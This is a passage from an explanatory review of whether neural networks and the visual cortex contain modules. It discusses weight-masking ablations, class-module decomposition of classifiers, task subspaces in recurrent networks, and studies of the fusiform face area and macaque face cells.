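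To test reuse, they trained networks to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, keeping only the last two digits of each result. Each sum had its own input and output units. To test specialisation, they trained other networks to either add or multiply two numbers, with the same input and output units for both operations and an extra input indicating which to perform. They tried both a feedforward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The table gives the accuracy after removing the weights that a mask had selected for one function. Guessing would give an accuracy of 1%.

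| Network and functions | First function's weights removed: first / second function | Second function's weights removed: first / second function |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, two sums | 20% / 94% | 92% / 21% |
| LSTM, two sums | 2% / 100% | 99% / 2% |
| Feedforward, addition and multiplication | 13% / 69% | 20% / 17% |
| LSTM, addition and multiplication | 2% / 6% | 1% / 2% |

The two sums show a clear double dissociation, so the networks had learned addition twice, even though both sums are the same operation on numbers from the same distribution. To check the method, the experimenters copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, which made the pairs indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost completely in those layers, so the method can detect reuse.

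Addition and multiplication separated much less well, even though they are different operations. A mask trained on addition left a subnetwork that added perfectly but could not multiply, which is why Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks tend to specialise. But removing the weights for multiplication also ruined addition, and in the LSTM either removal ruined both. The masks overlapped most in the input and output layers, and they acknowledge that the separation is limited. They conclude that whether two functions share weights depends more on whether they share inputs and outputs than on how similar they are.

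Other experiments also found little reuse. In one, a network learned to classify handwritten digits whose pixels had been scrambled differently for each task. It could have relearned only its first layer and reused the others, but the tasks shared less than 20% of the weights as long as unused weights were available. In another, a network translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. A mask trained on data in which "jump" appeared only on its own removed almost half of the output weights for jumping, and the remaining network failed on many combined commands. Some weights therefore served particular combinations, even though all combinations followed the same rules.

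These results count against the premise that a network learns a shared part once and reuses it. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard because the same weights have to move data to a module and transform the data. But a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so it doesn't have to relearn a wheel detector for each position. The two-sums result is therefore weak evidence about whether bicycles and wagons would share a wheel detector.

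### Removing the weights for one class

For image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues used the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained a mask on nine classes at a time, so that it would discard weights used only for the missing class. They also trained a control mask on all ten. They kept the output layer the same in both cases, since otherwise the mask could simply have disconnected the missing class's output unit.

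In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network that originally reached 93% accuracy, it fell by close to 100% for some classes. These networks therefore contained weights that were necessary for recognizing one class but not the others. When the experimenters trained the small network without dropout, the drop in accuracy per class was roughly 30 to 40% smaller.

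They also compared confusion matrices, tables that count how often a network assigns images of one class to another. With the weights for airplanes removed, the network often labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Removing the weights exclusive to cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa. Trucks and cars were also closely related, perhaps because both have tires and appear on roads.

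Csordás and colleagues infer that these classes rely on shared features. Their confusion matrices do not identify those features, but the errors are hard to explain if each class has a completely separate module. If a network recognised airplanes with entirely separate weights, there would be no particular reason for it to misclassify them as birds after those weights were removed. The experiment therefore found both class-specific weights and signs of patterns that several classes use.

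The removed weights pass the ablation test for a class module, but the experimenters searched for weights that would pass it. The small network has about 390,000 weights, which allow roughly $2^{390{,}000}$ masks, so one might suspect that training a mask for a class would always find a class module.

Leaving a class out when training a mask does not guarantee a large fall in accuracy on that class. In the four-class example of circles and squares with thick or thin outlines, suppose that one unit is active only for circles and another only for thick outlines. A mask trained without thick circles would have to keep both units, because the first is necessary for recognising thin circles and the second for recognising thick squares. The network would still recognise thick circles if its output layer were unchanged.

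Training a mask might still create a function instead of finding one already in the network. Zhou and colleagues showed in 2019 that masking a network with random weights can give it non-trivial accuracy. Csordás and colleagues tested for this by masking only the early or only the late layers of trained networks. Accuracy usually fell only a little, so the masked and unmasked layers still worked together. The exception was a very large network that computed two sums. Csordás and colleagues also trained masks twice for the same pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and the masks overlapped by 93% on average.

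These checks suggest that the masks find something real, but they do not establish that the weights represent a class. As with stripes and zebras, an antler detector would be hard to distinguish from a deer detector. Only deer have antlers among the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so a mask trained without deer would remove either one.

No photograph in the nine-class data shows an airplane, so any weight that raises the airplane score can only cause errors. Training the mask on this data therefore favours removing such weights, even without the penalty. The removed weights may perform only the last step in recognising airplanes from patterns that other classes share.

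### One module per class

Several software engineers have tried to divide classifiers into modules, one for each class. *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), an overview of one laboratory's papers, compares such classifiers to ordinary software, in which engineers can reuse or replace one part without rebuilding the rest. In the first of these papers, Pan and Rajan (2020) divided fully connected classifiers this way, and later work extended the method to convolutional and recurrent networks.

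*Modularizing while Training* (2023) defines the module for a class as the units and weights that the network uses to classify examples of that class. The coupling between two modules is the degree to which their weights overlap. This definition is weaker than the task-based one because two modules can share most of their weights.

Pan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, starts with a trained classifier and extracts a module for each class in three steps:

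1. Run training images of the class through the network and remove every unit that is inactive for all of them. What remains tends to assign every input to that class.
2. Restore some of the removed parts by also running images from other classes. With 200 classes and 1,000 images of the chosen class, the method uses five images from each of the others.
3. Replace the output layer with two outputs, one for the chosen class and one for everything else, and remove units that contribute only to the second.

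The method then recombines all the modules by a vote and compares their accuracy with the original classifier's. Pan tested three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The last column gives the overlap between an average module and the whole network, as a proportion.

| Network and dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy of recombined modules | Overlap with original |
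|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 87.0% | 0.75 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 78.6% | 0.51 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 84.5% | 0.41 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 46.3% | 45.6% | 0.63 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 44.5% | 41.2% | 0.52 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 45.7% | 44.9% | 0.68 |
| ResNet-20, ImageNet-200 | 33.2% | 32.6% | 0.75 |
| ResNet-32, ImageNet-200 | 31.8% | 31.5% | 0.72 |
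| ResNet-56, ImageNet-200 | 32.1% | 31.0% | 0.71 |

Extracting the modules lowered overall accuracy by only 1.77 percentage points on average. The modules could also help engineers repair a network. Pan gives the example of Google's photo app, which once labelled a Black woman as a gorilla. Google suppressed the label, but with class modules, engineers could replace the faulty module with one from a better network. *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) describes how developers could build a new classifier by testing the modules available for each class and combining the best ones.

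This is the strongest practical case for the task-based definition, but the overlap column weakens it as evidence about how networks work. If a module is a subset of the original network, the overlap is the fraction of the network it keeps. Even in the network with the smallest modules, where that fraction was 0.41, each part belonged to about four of the ten modules on average. In the ResNet-20 trained on the same data, each part belonged to seven or eight on average. The modules were also less portable across datasets. When Pan combined modules from different datasets, accuracy was 7.6% lower than after training a new model, whereas combining modules from the same dataset gave a gain of 2.5%.

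Networks can have more distinct class modules if engineers train them to. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, added three penalties to ordinary training. One encourages images of the same class to activate similar sets of units, another encourages images of different classes to activate different sets, and the third keeps the number of active units small. The first two compare activity vectors $y$ and $y'$ by their cosine similarity:

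$$\text{sim}(y,y')=\frac{y\cdot y'}{\lVert y\rVert\,\lVert y'\rVert}.$$

Since ReLU activity is never negative, this similarity is zero only when no unit is active for both images. Suppose bicycles activate a wheel unit and a frame unit, while wagons activate the same wheel unit and a unit for the wagon's box. If all active units have activity 1, the similarity is $\frac12$. To reduce it to zero, the network has to stop using the same wheel unit for both classes. The penalty therefore discourages the kind of sharing expected under the pattern-based definition.

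In tests on three convolutional networks and five datasets, this method preserved the original accuracy. Modules averaged as little as 2.1% of the network's weights and overlapped by as little as 1.4%. Swapping in a module from a stronger network raised accuracy by about 12% on the target class and 3.5% on other classes. Ngo and colleagues attribute the large overlaps in earlier work to the way trained networks connect their units. They note that early layers use many of the same units for edges and textures, and that even later layers often share units between classes. Their results show that a network can work well with class modules, but they say special training is needed because ordinary networks lack them.

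A network's behaviour can change even when its accuracy barely does. The recombined modules of the first network in the table had an accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 87.1% for the original. But the two could disagree on almost 26% of the images if they never made errors on the same ones.

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, based on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where a tiny change could switch the predicted class. The recombined modules may disagree with the original network on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs within distance $\tau$ of the boundary. Each pair of modules must also overlap by less than a set amount, and each module must be meaningfully smaller than the network. Without the last two conditions, several copies of the original network would count as a decomposition.

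Language models mostly passed this test, but vision models often failed. The result may depend on how the networks were divided, so a better division could still exist. However, most of the evidence for class modules comes from image classifiers, and Lee and colleagues found that behaviour near the boundary often changed in these models.

### Networks that share computations between tasks

Each of these classifiers has many classes but only one task. Networks trained on several tasks provide another test of the task-based definition, because a module might serve one task or a step that several tasks share.

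In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 20 related tasks from cognitive science. According to The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, they found clusters of units with similar patterns of activity, and the network represented similar aspects of different tasks in similar ways. To sort units by task, they used a measure called fractional task variance, which Saha and colleagues later adopted. For unit $i$ and tasks $A$ and $B$, it is

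$$\mathrm{FTV}_i(A,B)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i)-\mathrm{Var}_B(h_i)}{\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i)+\mathrm{Var}_B(h_i)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_A(h_i)$ is how much the unit's activity varies between trials of task $A$. The measure is 1 if the unit varies only in task $A$, $-1$ if it varies only in task $B$, and 0 if it varies equally in both. Saha and colleagues count a unit as specialised if the value is above 0.5 or below $-0.5$, which means that it varies more than three times as much in one task as in the other.

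The measure is based on responses, so it doesn't show what each unit contributes. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues, 2024) summarises the removal experiments by Yang's group and a later study. In both, damaging a cluster affected only a set of related tasks. This does not fit the task-based definition well if each task is supposed to have its own module.

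In a 2024 paper, Laura Driscoll, David Sussillo and Krishna Shenoy studied what such clusters compute. They treated a recurrent network as a dynamical system, whose activity at each moment depends on its previous activity and current input. They looked for fixed points, where the activity stays the same as long as the input does not change.

A network with one unit shows how a fixed point can store information. Suppose the unit's next activity is $\tanh(2h)$, where $h$ is its current activity. Its fixed points are 0 and about $\pm 0.96$. Activity slightly above 0 grows toward $0.96$, and activity slightly below 0 falls toward $-0.96$. The unit can therefore store a choice between left and right after the stimulus disappears. A network could use the same mechanism in any task that requires remembering such a choice.

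Driscoll and colleagues use the term "dynamical motif" for a set of fixed points that carries out a computation. As The Transmitter reports, they trained a network on 15 tasks and found that tasks with similar requirements shared motifs. For example, two tasks that needed working memory could use the same motif to store information. Deleting a cluster of units hurt performance only on tasks that used the motifs in that cluster. A network that had already learned related tasks could reuse its motifs in a new task, while a network without relevant training struggled to learn it.

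A motif resembles a module defined by its operation. It could also represent a pattern, such as the location of a remembered stimulus, but the tasks share the need to store it. The result seems to conflict with that of the network that learned addition twice, possibly because Csordás's two sums used different inputs and outputs, while networks in this line of research often use the same ones for many tasks. In Saha and colleagues' version, all eleven tasks used the same input and output channels, plus a signal identifying the task. This fits Csordás's conclusion that shared inputs and outputs encourage shared weights, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

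Tanner and colleagues looked for modules without naming their functions in advance. They grouped units with correlated activity by maximising the modularity score $Q$. In a network that had to decide which of two stimuli was stronger on average, they found four modules. Two tracked which stimulus was stronger so far, one for each possible answer, and the other two responded to the signal that controlled when to answer. Tanner and colleagues then removed the modules' outgoing connections and measured accuracy separately for trials with each correct answer. However, the stronger stimulus is always the correct answer, so the first two modules fit both definitions.

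### Removing subspaces

Let $h$ be a layer's activity. To find separate subspaces for two tasks, Saha and colleagues looked for a transformation $Q$ (unrelated to the modularity score) that would divide the activity into three blocks:

$$Qh=(z_A,z_B,z_{\text{res}}).$$

Block $z_A$ should contain enough information for task $A$, and block $z_B$ enough for task $B$. The residual $z_{\text{res}}$ contains everything else. During training, a simple readout predicts the correct answer for task $A$ from $z_A$ alone, and another does the same for task $B$ from $z_B$. To test the result, the experimenters set one block to zero at every time step, convert the activity back with $Q^{-1}$, and let the network continue.

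Saha and colleagues considered three types of transformation. A permutation only changes the order of the units, so each block is a group of units. An orthogonal transformation can also rotate the representation, but the blocks remain at right angles to one another. An invertible transformation can stretch and skew the representation as well, as long as it loses no information. They limited how much it could stretch some directions relative to others.

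The third type matters when two functions use directions that are not perpendicular. Suppose one unit's activity is $w+f$ and another's is $f$, where $w$ and $f$ are again the strengths of wheels and fur. An invertible transformation can separate the two by subtracting the second activity from the first, which gives $w$. A rotation cannot separate them because changes in $w$ move the activity along $(1,0)$ while changes in $f$ move it along $(1,1)$. If removing one of two perpendicular directions erases one pattern completely, removing the other leaves part of the second pattern.

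To score a double dissociation, the experimenters measured how much accuracy fell on each task after each removal. Let $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$ be the losses on the tasks they meant to disrupt, and $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ the unintended losses on the other task. The score is

$$\max\big(\min(\Delta_A,\Delta_B)-\max(\delta_A,\delta_B),\,0\big).$$

In one experiment, a network received noisy information about motion and colour, and had to report one or the other depending on a cue. It was correct on 87.2% of trials for both. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on motion and 3.6 on colour. Removing the colour subspace lowered it by 31.4 points on colour and 2.6 on motion. The score is therefore $0.314-0.036=0.278$. With two possible answers, guessing is right half the time, so a perfect dissociation that reduced accuracy to chance would score only about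 0.37. Scores from tasks with different chance levels are therefore not directly comparable.

For the two unrelated tasks, responding opposite to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two, the scores depended on the activation function:

| What the experimenters removed | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces after an orthogonal transformation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
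| Subspaces after an invertible transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The search is imperfect, since every orthogonal transformation is also invertible and the true best score for invertible transformations can't be lower than the best score for orthogonal ones. A low score could therefore mean that the search missed a separation.

Saha and colleagues tested whether such a flexible search could find a separation anywhere, which is also a concern with masks. In ten networks trained on the motion and colour task, the transformations they had learned scored 0.261 on average. Random transformations that stretched the representation by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and transformations trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010, so flexibility alone does not explain the result.

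The method also found almost no double dissociation between tasks that share computations. The task of choosing the stronger stimulus was paired with two variants, one in which a delay separated the stimuli and one in which the network had to ignore a second source of input. Even with the most favourable settings, neither pair scored above about 0.05 in either type of network. If every task had its own separate module, these pairs should have separated too. The result fits the idea of shared motifs, but a low score doesn't rule out separate modules for different computations. A network might compare stimuli with one module and store them during a delay with another. Removing the memory module would disrupt only the delayed task, but removing the comparison module would disrupt both. The score would be close to zero because no part of the network is needed only for the simpler task.

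The motion and colour experiment also shows that a representation can contain information that does not affect behaviour. An earlier method looked for the single direction that best predicted each property. The directions it found explained 77% of the variation in motion and 76% in colour, yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The subspaces that did affect accuracy when removed had about 15 dimensions each, out of 256. Removing the residual, the part of the representation outside these subspaces, lowered accuracy to about 72% on both motion and colour, so part of it supported both decisions.

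### Content, style and brain activity

Saha and colleagues used retrieval instead of ablation for pretrained vision and language models. The two properties in the vision experiments were content (the objects and their arrangement) and style (texture, colour and artistic rendering). The researchers combined 800 photographs with the styles of 800 paintings to create 640,000 training images. Training pulled together images with the same content in one subspace and images with the same style in the other. The test set combined 100 new photographs with 100 new styles, so each image shared its content with 99 of the other 9,999 images and its style with another 99, or about 1% in each case.

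For Swin-Base, a transformer model, the table compares how often neighbours shared a property in the intended subspace with how often they did in the other. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

| Transformation | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

When the researchers shuffled the labels, the ratios stayed close to 1. The method also failed to separate an image's exact content from its category in a set of handwritten digits, as expected, because the content determines the category. Content and style did not separate in every model. In ResNets, the style ratio was below 1.3 even with an invertible transformation.

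The language experiments used sentences that shared either meaning or grammatical structure. For Pythia 410M, a small language model, Saha and colleagues measured each subspace's retrieval advantage over the other as a fraction of its own accuracy. With whole units, the syntactic subspace's advantage was 0.33 for grammatical structure, and the semantic subspace's was 0.16 for meaning. With invertible transformations, these advantages rose to 0.94 and 0.66.

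Retrieving these properties is weak evidence that the models use them separately, because an invertible transformation can greatly amplify a weak signal that has little influence on the output. In some settings, the transformations for Swin-Base stretched certain directions thousands of times more than others. Another reason for caution is that the motion and colour directions did not affect behaviour. Saha and colleagues propose removing the content subspace and checking whether the model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures.

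The researchers chose content and style in advance. These are closer to patterns than to classes, since each can appear with many versions of the other. The experiment did not compare this division with a division by class, so it does not show that content and style are the model's main parts. It is also unknown whether the method can separate more than two functions at once.

Saha and colleagues then used the subspaces to predict brain activity measured with fMRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. For the visual cortex, they fitted and tested the predictions on four people's responses to the same 1,000 photographs. The style subspace better predicted activity in early visual areas, which respond to simple features, while the content subspace better predicted activity in later areas, which help recognise objects. In language areas, the semantic subspace predicted activity better than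 the syntactic one. The original sentence representations did better than either, so activity there seems to reflect both kinds of information. The researchers also generated images from the sentences, and the content of those images predicted activity in the language areas better than their style did.

These comparisons show which information in a model best matches activity in each brain area. They do not show that the brain keeps content and style in separate modules, because one area could represent both and still match one subspace better than the other. They also do not replace the missing ablation tests, because a model could represent a property in a way that matches the brain without using it to produce its output.

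## Evidence from the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about the fusiform face area (FFA), a region on the underside of the human brain that responds strongly to pictures of faces. The FFA is part of the ventral visual stream, the series of brain areas that recognise objects. Some neuroscientists regard the FFA as a module for faces, while others think it represents visual features that faces happen to have, such as rounded outlines, and that other things share to a lesser degree.

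These positions match the task-based and pattern-based definitions only roughly, because the brain does not receive a list of labels and a whole face is itself a pattern that recurs across many scenes. The dispute therefore mixes two questions: whether the region responds to whole faces or to simpler features, and whether anything besides face recognition depends on it.

### Selective responses and brain damage

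To find the fusiform face area (FFA), researchers show people faces and other images during an fMRI scan and look for voxels, small blocks of brain tissue, that respond more to the faces. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues proposed a face module on this basis in 1997. Researchers soon proposed similar regions for body parts and for scenes, the latter called the parahippocampal place area (PPA). In each case the evidence was a stronger response to one kind of image, as Blauch, Aminoff and Tarr note in *Functionally localized representations contain distributed information*. These regions get their names from their average responses, according to Mur, Ruff and colleagues (2012) in *Categorical, Yet Graded*, and an average can hide differences between individual images.

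Selective damage is stronger evidence. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) counts it among the best arguments for modules, along with magnetic stimulation, electrical stimulation and drugs that inactivate a region. *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that stimulating face-selective areas in primates, including humans, distorts the appearance of faces but not of other objects.

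These interventions are the biological counterpart of ablation, and they favour the task-based definition. Like any double dissociation, however, they separate only the functions that researchers tested. Only a few categories have their own regions, and Prince and colleagues point out that the modular account does not explain how the brain represents the rest.

### Other categories in the face area

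Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex*, challenged the idea of separate regions. They scanned people looking at faces, cats, five categories of man-made objects and nonsense pictures. The dataset's entry in the NeuroVault archive lists six participants. The researchers tested whether the whole pattern of strong and weak responses, rather than only the strongest ones, revealed what a person was seeing.

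Each category produced a distinct pattern of brain activity. Haxby and colleagues could still identify a category after excluding the regions that responded most to it. They could also tell all the categories apart using only the regions that responded most to a single category. They concluded that faces and objects have widely distributed, overlapping representations. In *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition*, Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby (2004) tested the claim again by training a neural network to identify categories from brain activity. The network was right 83% of the time on new data.

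These results are evidence against a region that responds only to faces, but not against a region that only face recognition depends on, because information about other categories can be a by-product. Suppose a face module's average response is 1.0 to a face, 0.3 to a clock, which is round, and 0.1 to a house, with random variation of standard deviation 0.1. An observer shown only clocks and houses who guessed "clock" whenever the response exceeded 0.2 would be right about 84% of the time. Averaging four voxels with independent variation would raise this to about 98%, even if the brain never used the module to recognise clocks or houses.

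Blauch and colleagues found the same effect in VGG-Face, an artificial network trained only to tell more than 2,000 individual faces apart. They showed it scenes, body parts and objects, and trained a classifier on the activity of 4,096 units just before the output. The classifier separated scenes from body parts and from objects perfectly, and body parts from objects better than chance. Finding information about other categories therefore cannot rule out a face module. The argument assumes that images without faces reach the module, and Blauch and colleagues acknowledge that the brain may filter many of them out first.

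Differences in how much information each region contains have not settled the question either. Blauch and colleagues recount that in 2002 Spiridon and Kanwisher compared equal numbers of voxels and found the FFA especially informative for distinguishing faces from other things, but less informative for distinguishing two non-face categories. Although this looks like specialisation, Cowell and Cottrell reproduced such results in 2013 with a model that had no built-in modules and learned to arrange similar images on a two-dimensional map. Blauch and colleagues object that this model only sorted images into six categories, whereas people also recognise individual faces, which may be what a face module is for.

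### What face cells respond to

A voxel combines the activity of many neurons, so neighbouring cells for faces and for clocks could look like a single mixed population. Recordings from individual neurons avoid this problem. Macaques have clusters of face-selective neurons, called face patches, in the inferotemporal cortex, a large region that recognises objects. These neurons also respond partly to clocks, fruits and single eyes (Ponce, Livingstone and Kreiman, 2022), so it is unclear whether they represent faces as a category or only visual features related to faces.

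In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) recorded from neurons in and around these patches while monkeys viewed 447 faces and 932 other objects. A cell's responses to the objects predicted how strongly it favoured faces, whereas they might have revealed little about this preference if face cells had a special code for faces. Colour and simple shape properties could not account for the relationship. The responses to objects also gave information about the cell that its responses to faces did not. Networks trained on ImageNet predicted the cells' responses better than networks trained only on faces.

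Illusory faces provide similar evidence. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024) reports that objects that look like faces activate face cells mostly because of the parts where the eyes would be. One such part might be an egg yolk, which doesn't look especially like an eye on its own.

*The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020) found that face cells also respond to the place where a face would normally be on a body, even if something else is there. A list of facial features would not predict this response, but a larger pattern that includes the body might.

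Most of this evidence supports the pattern-based definition as a description of what the cells represent, but it does not show which abilities depend on them. A group of cells could respond to roundness and dark spots, and therefore weakly to clocks, while later areas use its signal only to recognise faces. Removing the group would then impair face recognition and leave clock recognition intact. Lange and colleagues measured the same gap between units' responses and their effects in artificial networks.

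### A code that changes within a tenth of a second

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found support for both accounts in the same cells. They described each image by a vector $f$ of 60 numbers, derived from a late layer of AlexNet, and modelled a cell's response as

$$r = c\cdot f.$$

The vector $c$ is the cell's axis, the direction from images that activate the cell weakly to images that activate it strongly. If a face cell responds to faces by the same rule as to other objects, its axis should be the same whether researchers estimate it from faces or from other objects.

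Shi and colleagues recorded from three macaques as each viewed more than 1,000 faces and 1,392 other objects. Over the whole response, the face and object axes were uncorrelated. The object axes of different cells pointed in similar directions, toward the part of the space that contains faces, while their face axes pointed in many directions.

When the response was analysed in 20-millisecond windows, the two axes were aligned between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared. The face axis then changed abruptly, and in 62% of the cells in one patch it reversed along the two main dimensions. The cells also began to respond to finer differences between faces, such as the distance between the eyes. Neither objects nor headless animal bodies caused this change, even though the bodies activated the cells more strongly than some faces did.

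Shi and colleagues interpret this as a shift from detecting a face to telling faces apart. Faces they reconstructed from the cells' later responses were more identifiable than those from the early responses, when enough cells contributed. Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that the change could also reflect perceptual organisation or conscious experience.

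The finding is compatible with that of Vinken and colleagues. If the object axes point toward faces, a cell's responses to objects should predict how strongly it favours faces in general, but not which individual faces it favours after the switch.

The later code is specific to faces, as the task-based definition would suggest, but the patterns it represents, such as the distance between the eyes, occur only in faces. As with stripes and zebras, we cannot tell from the responses alone which definition applies. Shi and colleagues also found weaker switching in neurons outside the face patches, for the images those neurons responded to most, so the switching mechanism may be general even if the later code is specific to faces.

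### Networks with two tasks

With artificial networks, researchers can change the tasks while keeping the images the same. In *Visual pathways from the perspective of cost functions*, Scholte, Losch and colleagues trained two versions of AlexNet on the same set of about half a million photographs with three-letter labels printed over them. Both networks had to sort the objects into 234 narrow classes. One also had to sort them into 15 broader classes, a closely related task, while the other had to recognise which of 15 labels was printed on the photograph.

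The experimenters then estimated how much each unit contributed to each task by averaging out its activity and measuring the effect on the output. Units in the second to fifth layers contributed about equally to both tasks when the tasks were related. With unrelated tasks, units were shared less in layers closer to the output, although every layer still had some units that contributed to both. Even in the first layer, units were shared less than expected, perhaps because recognising letters requires little more than detecting horizontal and vertical lines.

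Since the images were the same, the tasks must have influenced how the networks divided their units. This supports the task-based definition, particularly for later layers. But letters and objects also consist of different patterns, so a detector for letter strokes might serve only the reading task because it doesn't help with object recognition. The comparison also used only one network for each pair of tasks.

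Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, applied a similar approach to faces. Networks trained to recognise objects were poor at recognising faces, and vice versa. Networks trained on both tasks formed separate systems for them. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages used general visual machinery and only the final stages relied on components for faces. Kanwisher, who took part in the study, told MIT News that the brain has a separate face system because "that is what an optimized solution looks like".

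This result supports the task-based definition more clearly than the decoding studies support the pattern-based one, but the experimenters chose the two tasks. Dobs and colleagues also found that other visual categories separated to varying degrees, so some categories have more distinct systems than others.

A separate face system could still be made of feature detectors. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained to recognise both faces and objects tend to respond to some objects as if they were faces, as humans do. Training a network to recognise faces therefore does not restrict its face-related responses to real faces.

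### Face units without labels

Prince and colleagues tested whether face selectivity requires a face task at all. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs without any labels, using a method called Barlow Twins. The method distorts each photograph in two ways and runs both versions through the network. If $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between output $i$ for one version and output $j$ for the other across many photographs, training minimises

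$$\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_{i\ne j}C_{ij}^2.$$

The first term encourages each output to stay the same despite the distortions, and the second encourages different outputs to carry different information. Neither term refers to faces or any other category.

The experimenters then looked for selective units much as neuroscientists look for the FFA. They showed the network faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects, and selected units that responded significantly more to one category than to each of the others. In one late layer, 35.7% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words.

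*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) raised the possibility that face selectivity could arise without training. Prince and colleagues found that 14.6% of the units in the same layer of an untrained network passed their test, but this selectivity did not carry over to a second set of images.

To find out what the units contributed, they trained an output layer to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes from the network's activity. They then set each group of selective units to zero in turn. The damage was greatest for these classes:

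| Units removed | Classes with the largest losses |
|---|---|
| Face units | Several dog breeds, "seat belt", "cradle" |
| Body units | Animals and clothing |
| Scene units | Places and large objects |
| Word units | Insects, "padlock", "wallet", "dust jacket" |

Removing the face units lowered top-five accuracy (how often the right class was among the network's top five answers) by an average of 53.2 percentage points on the ten most affected classes, while removing the scene units raised it by 2.4 points on the same classes. Across all 1,000 classes, the effects of removing different groups were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02.

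The groups had clearly distinct functions, but they were not modules for single classes. ImageNet has no class for faces, and in this network a face is a pattern that recurs in photographs of dogs, cradles and people wearing seat belts. The result therefore favours the pattern-based definition.

The more strongly a class normally activated a group of units, the more accuracy it tended to lose when those units were removed. The average correlation was −0.57, so activity accounted for about a third of the variation in accuracy loss between classes. Removing the same number of random units produced almost no such relationship.

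Prince and colleagues place their account between the modular and distributed views. They propose that all the units together form one code that distinguishes images, but that recognising any one class requires only a small part of it. They support this with an output layer trained with a penalty on large weights. About 85% of its weights were close to zero, yet its accuracy was only about one percentage point lower than without the penalty.

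The face units also predicted activity in one part of the FFA better than a network trained only to identify people did, with an average correlation across eight participants of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the network. However, as with the content and style subspaces, a good match does not show what the brain region is for.

A defender of face modules can reply that this network never had to tell one person from another. Prince and colleagues cite work by Dobs's group in which networks trained only to categorise objects failed to tell people apart. Prince and colleagues predict that a network trained without labels would learn to do so if its photographs included many different faces, but they haven't tested this.

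Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, compared such units with the brain in more detail. They measured how 32 people and eight networks trained without labels responded to 40 kinds of image. The face units' average responses correlated with those of the FFA at 0.73, and at 0.59 excluding faces. Both the FFA and the face units responded more to round objects than to angular ones, and more to animals than to inanimate objects. The difference between animals and objects persisted when the researchers made the images unrecognisable, which is strong evidence that simpler features influence the FFA.

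The networks matched the FFA only partly. The FFA responded more to cartoon faces and to isolated eyes than to ordinary objects, but only one of the eight networks showed this preference for cartoon faces, and four showed it for isolated eyes.

Janini and Cichy say that their claim concerns how selective features arise, and that these features may still have specialised functions. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel, 2026) also addresses where specialisation comes from. The more upright faces from one group its networks were trained on, the more human-like their difficulty with upside-down faces and with faces from other groups. The result shows that experience can produce these effects, but not which parts of a network or brain they depend on.

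### From cortex to artificial networks

Space inside the skull is limited, and longer connections take up more of it and use more energy, so cells that work together benefit from being close together. Scholte and colleagues expect unrelated tasks to end up in separate regions when the brain has to perform them well and keep its wiring short.

In an ordinary artificial network, there is no advantage to placing connected units close together. Swapping any two units in a fully connected layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A module's units could therefore be scattered throughout the layer, so the absence of a visible cluster is not evidence against a module. Branched networks such as InceptionV1 are a partial exception, because units cannot be swapped freely between branches. In the cortex, a cluster may partly reflect the advantage of short wiring rather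 than how separate its function is.

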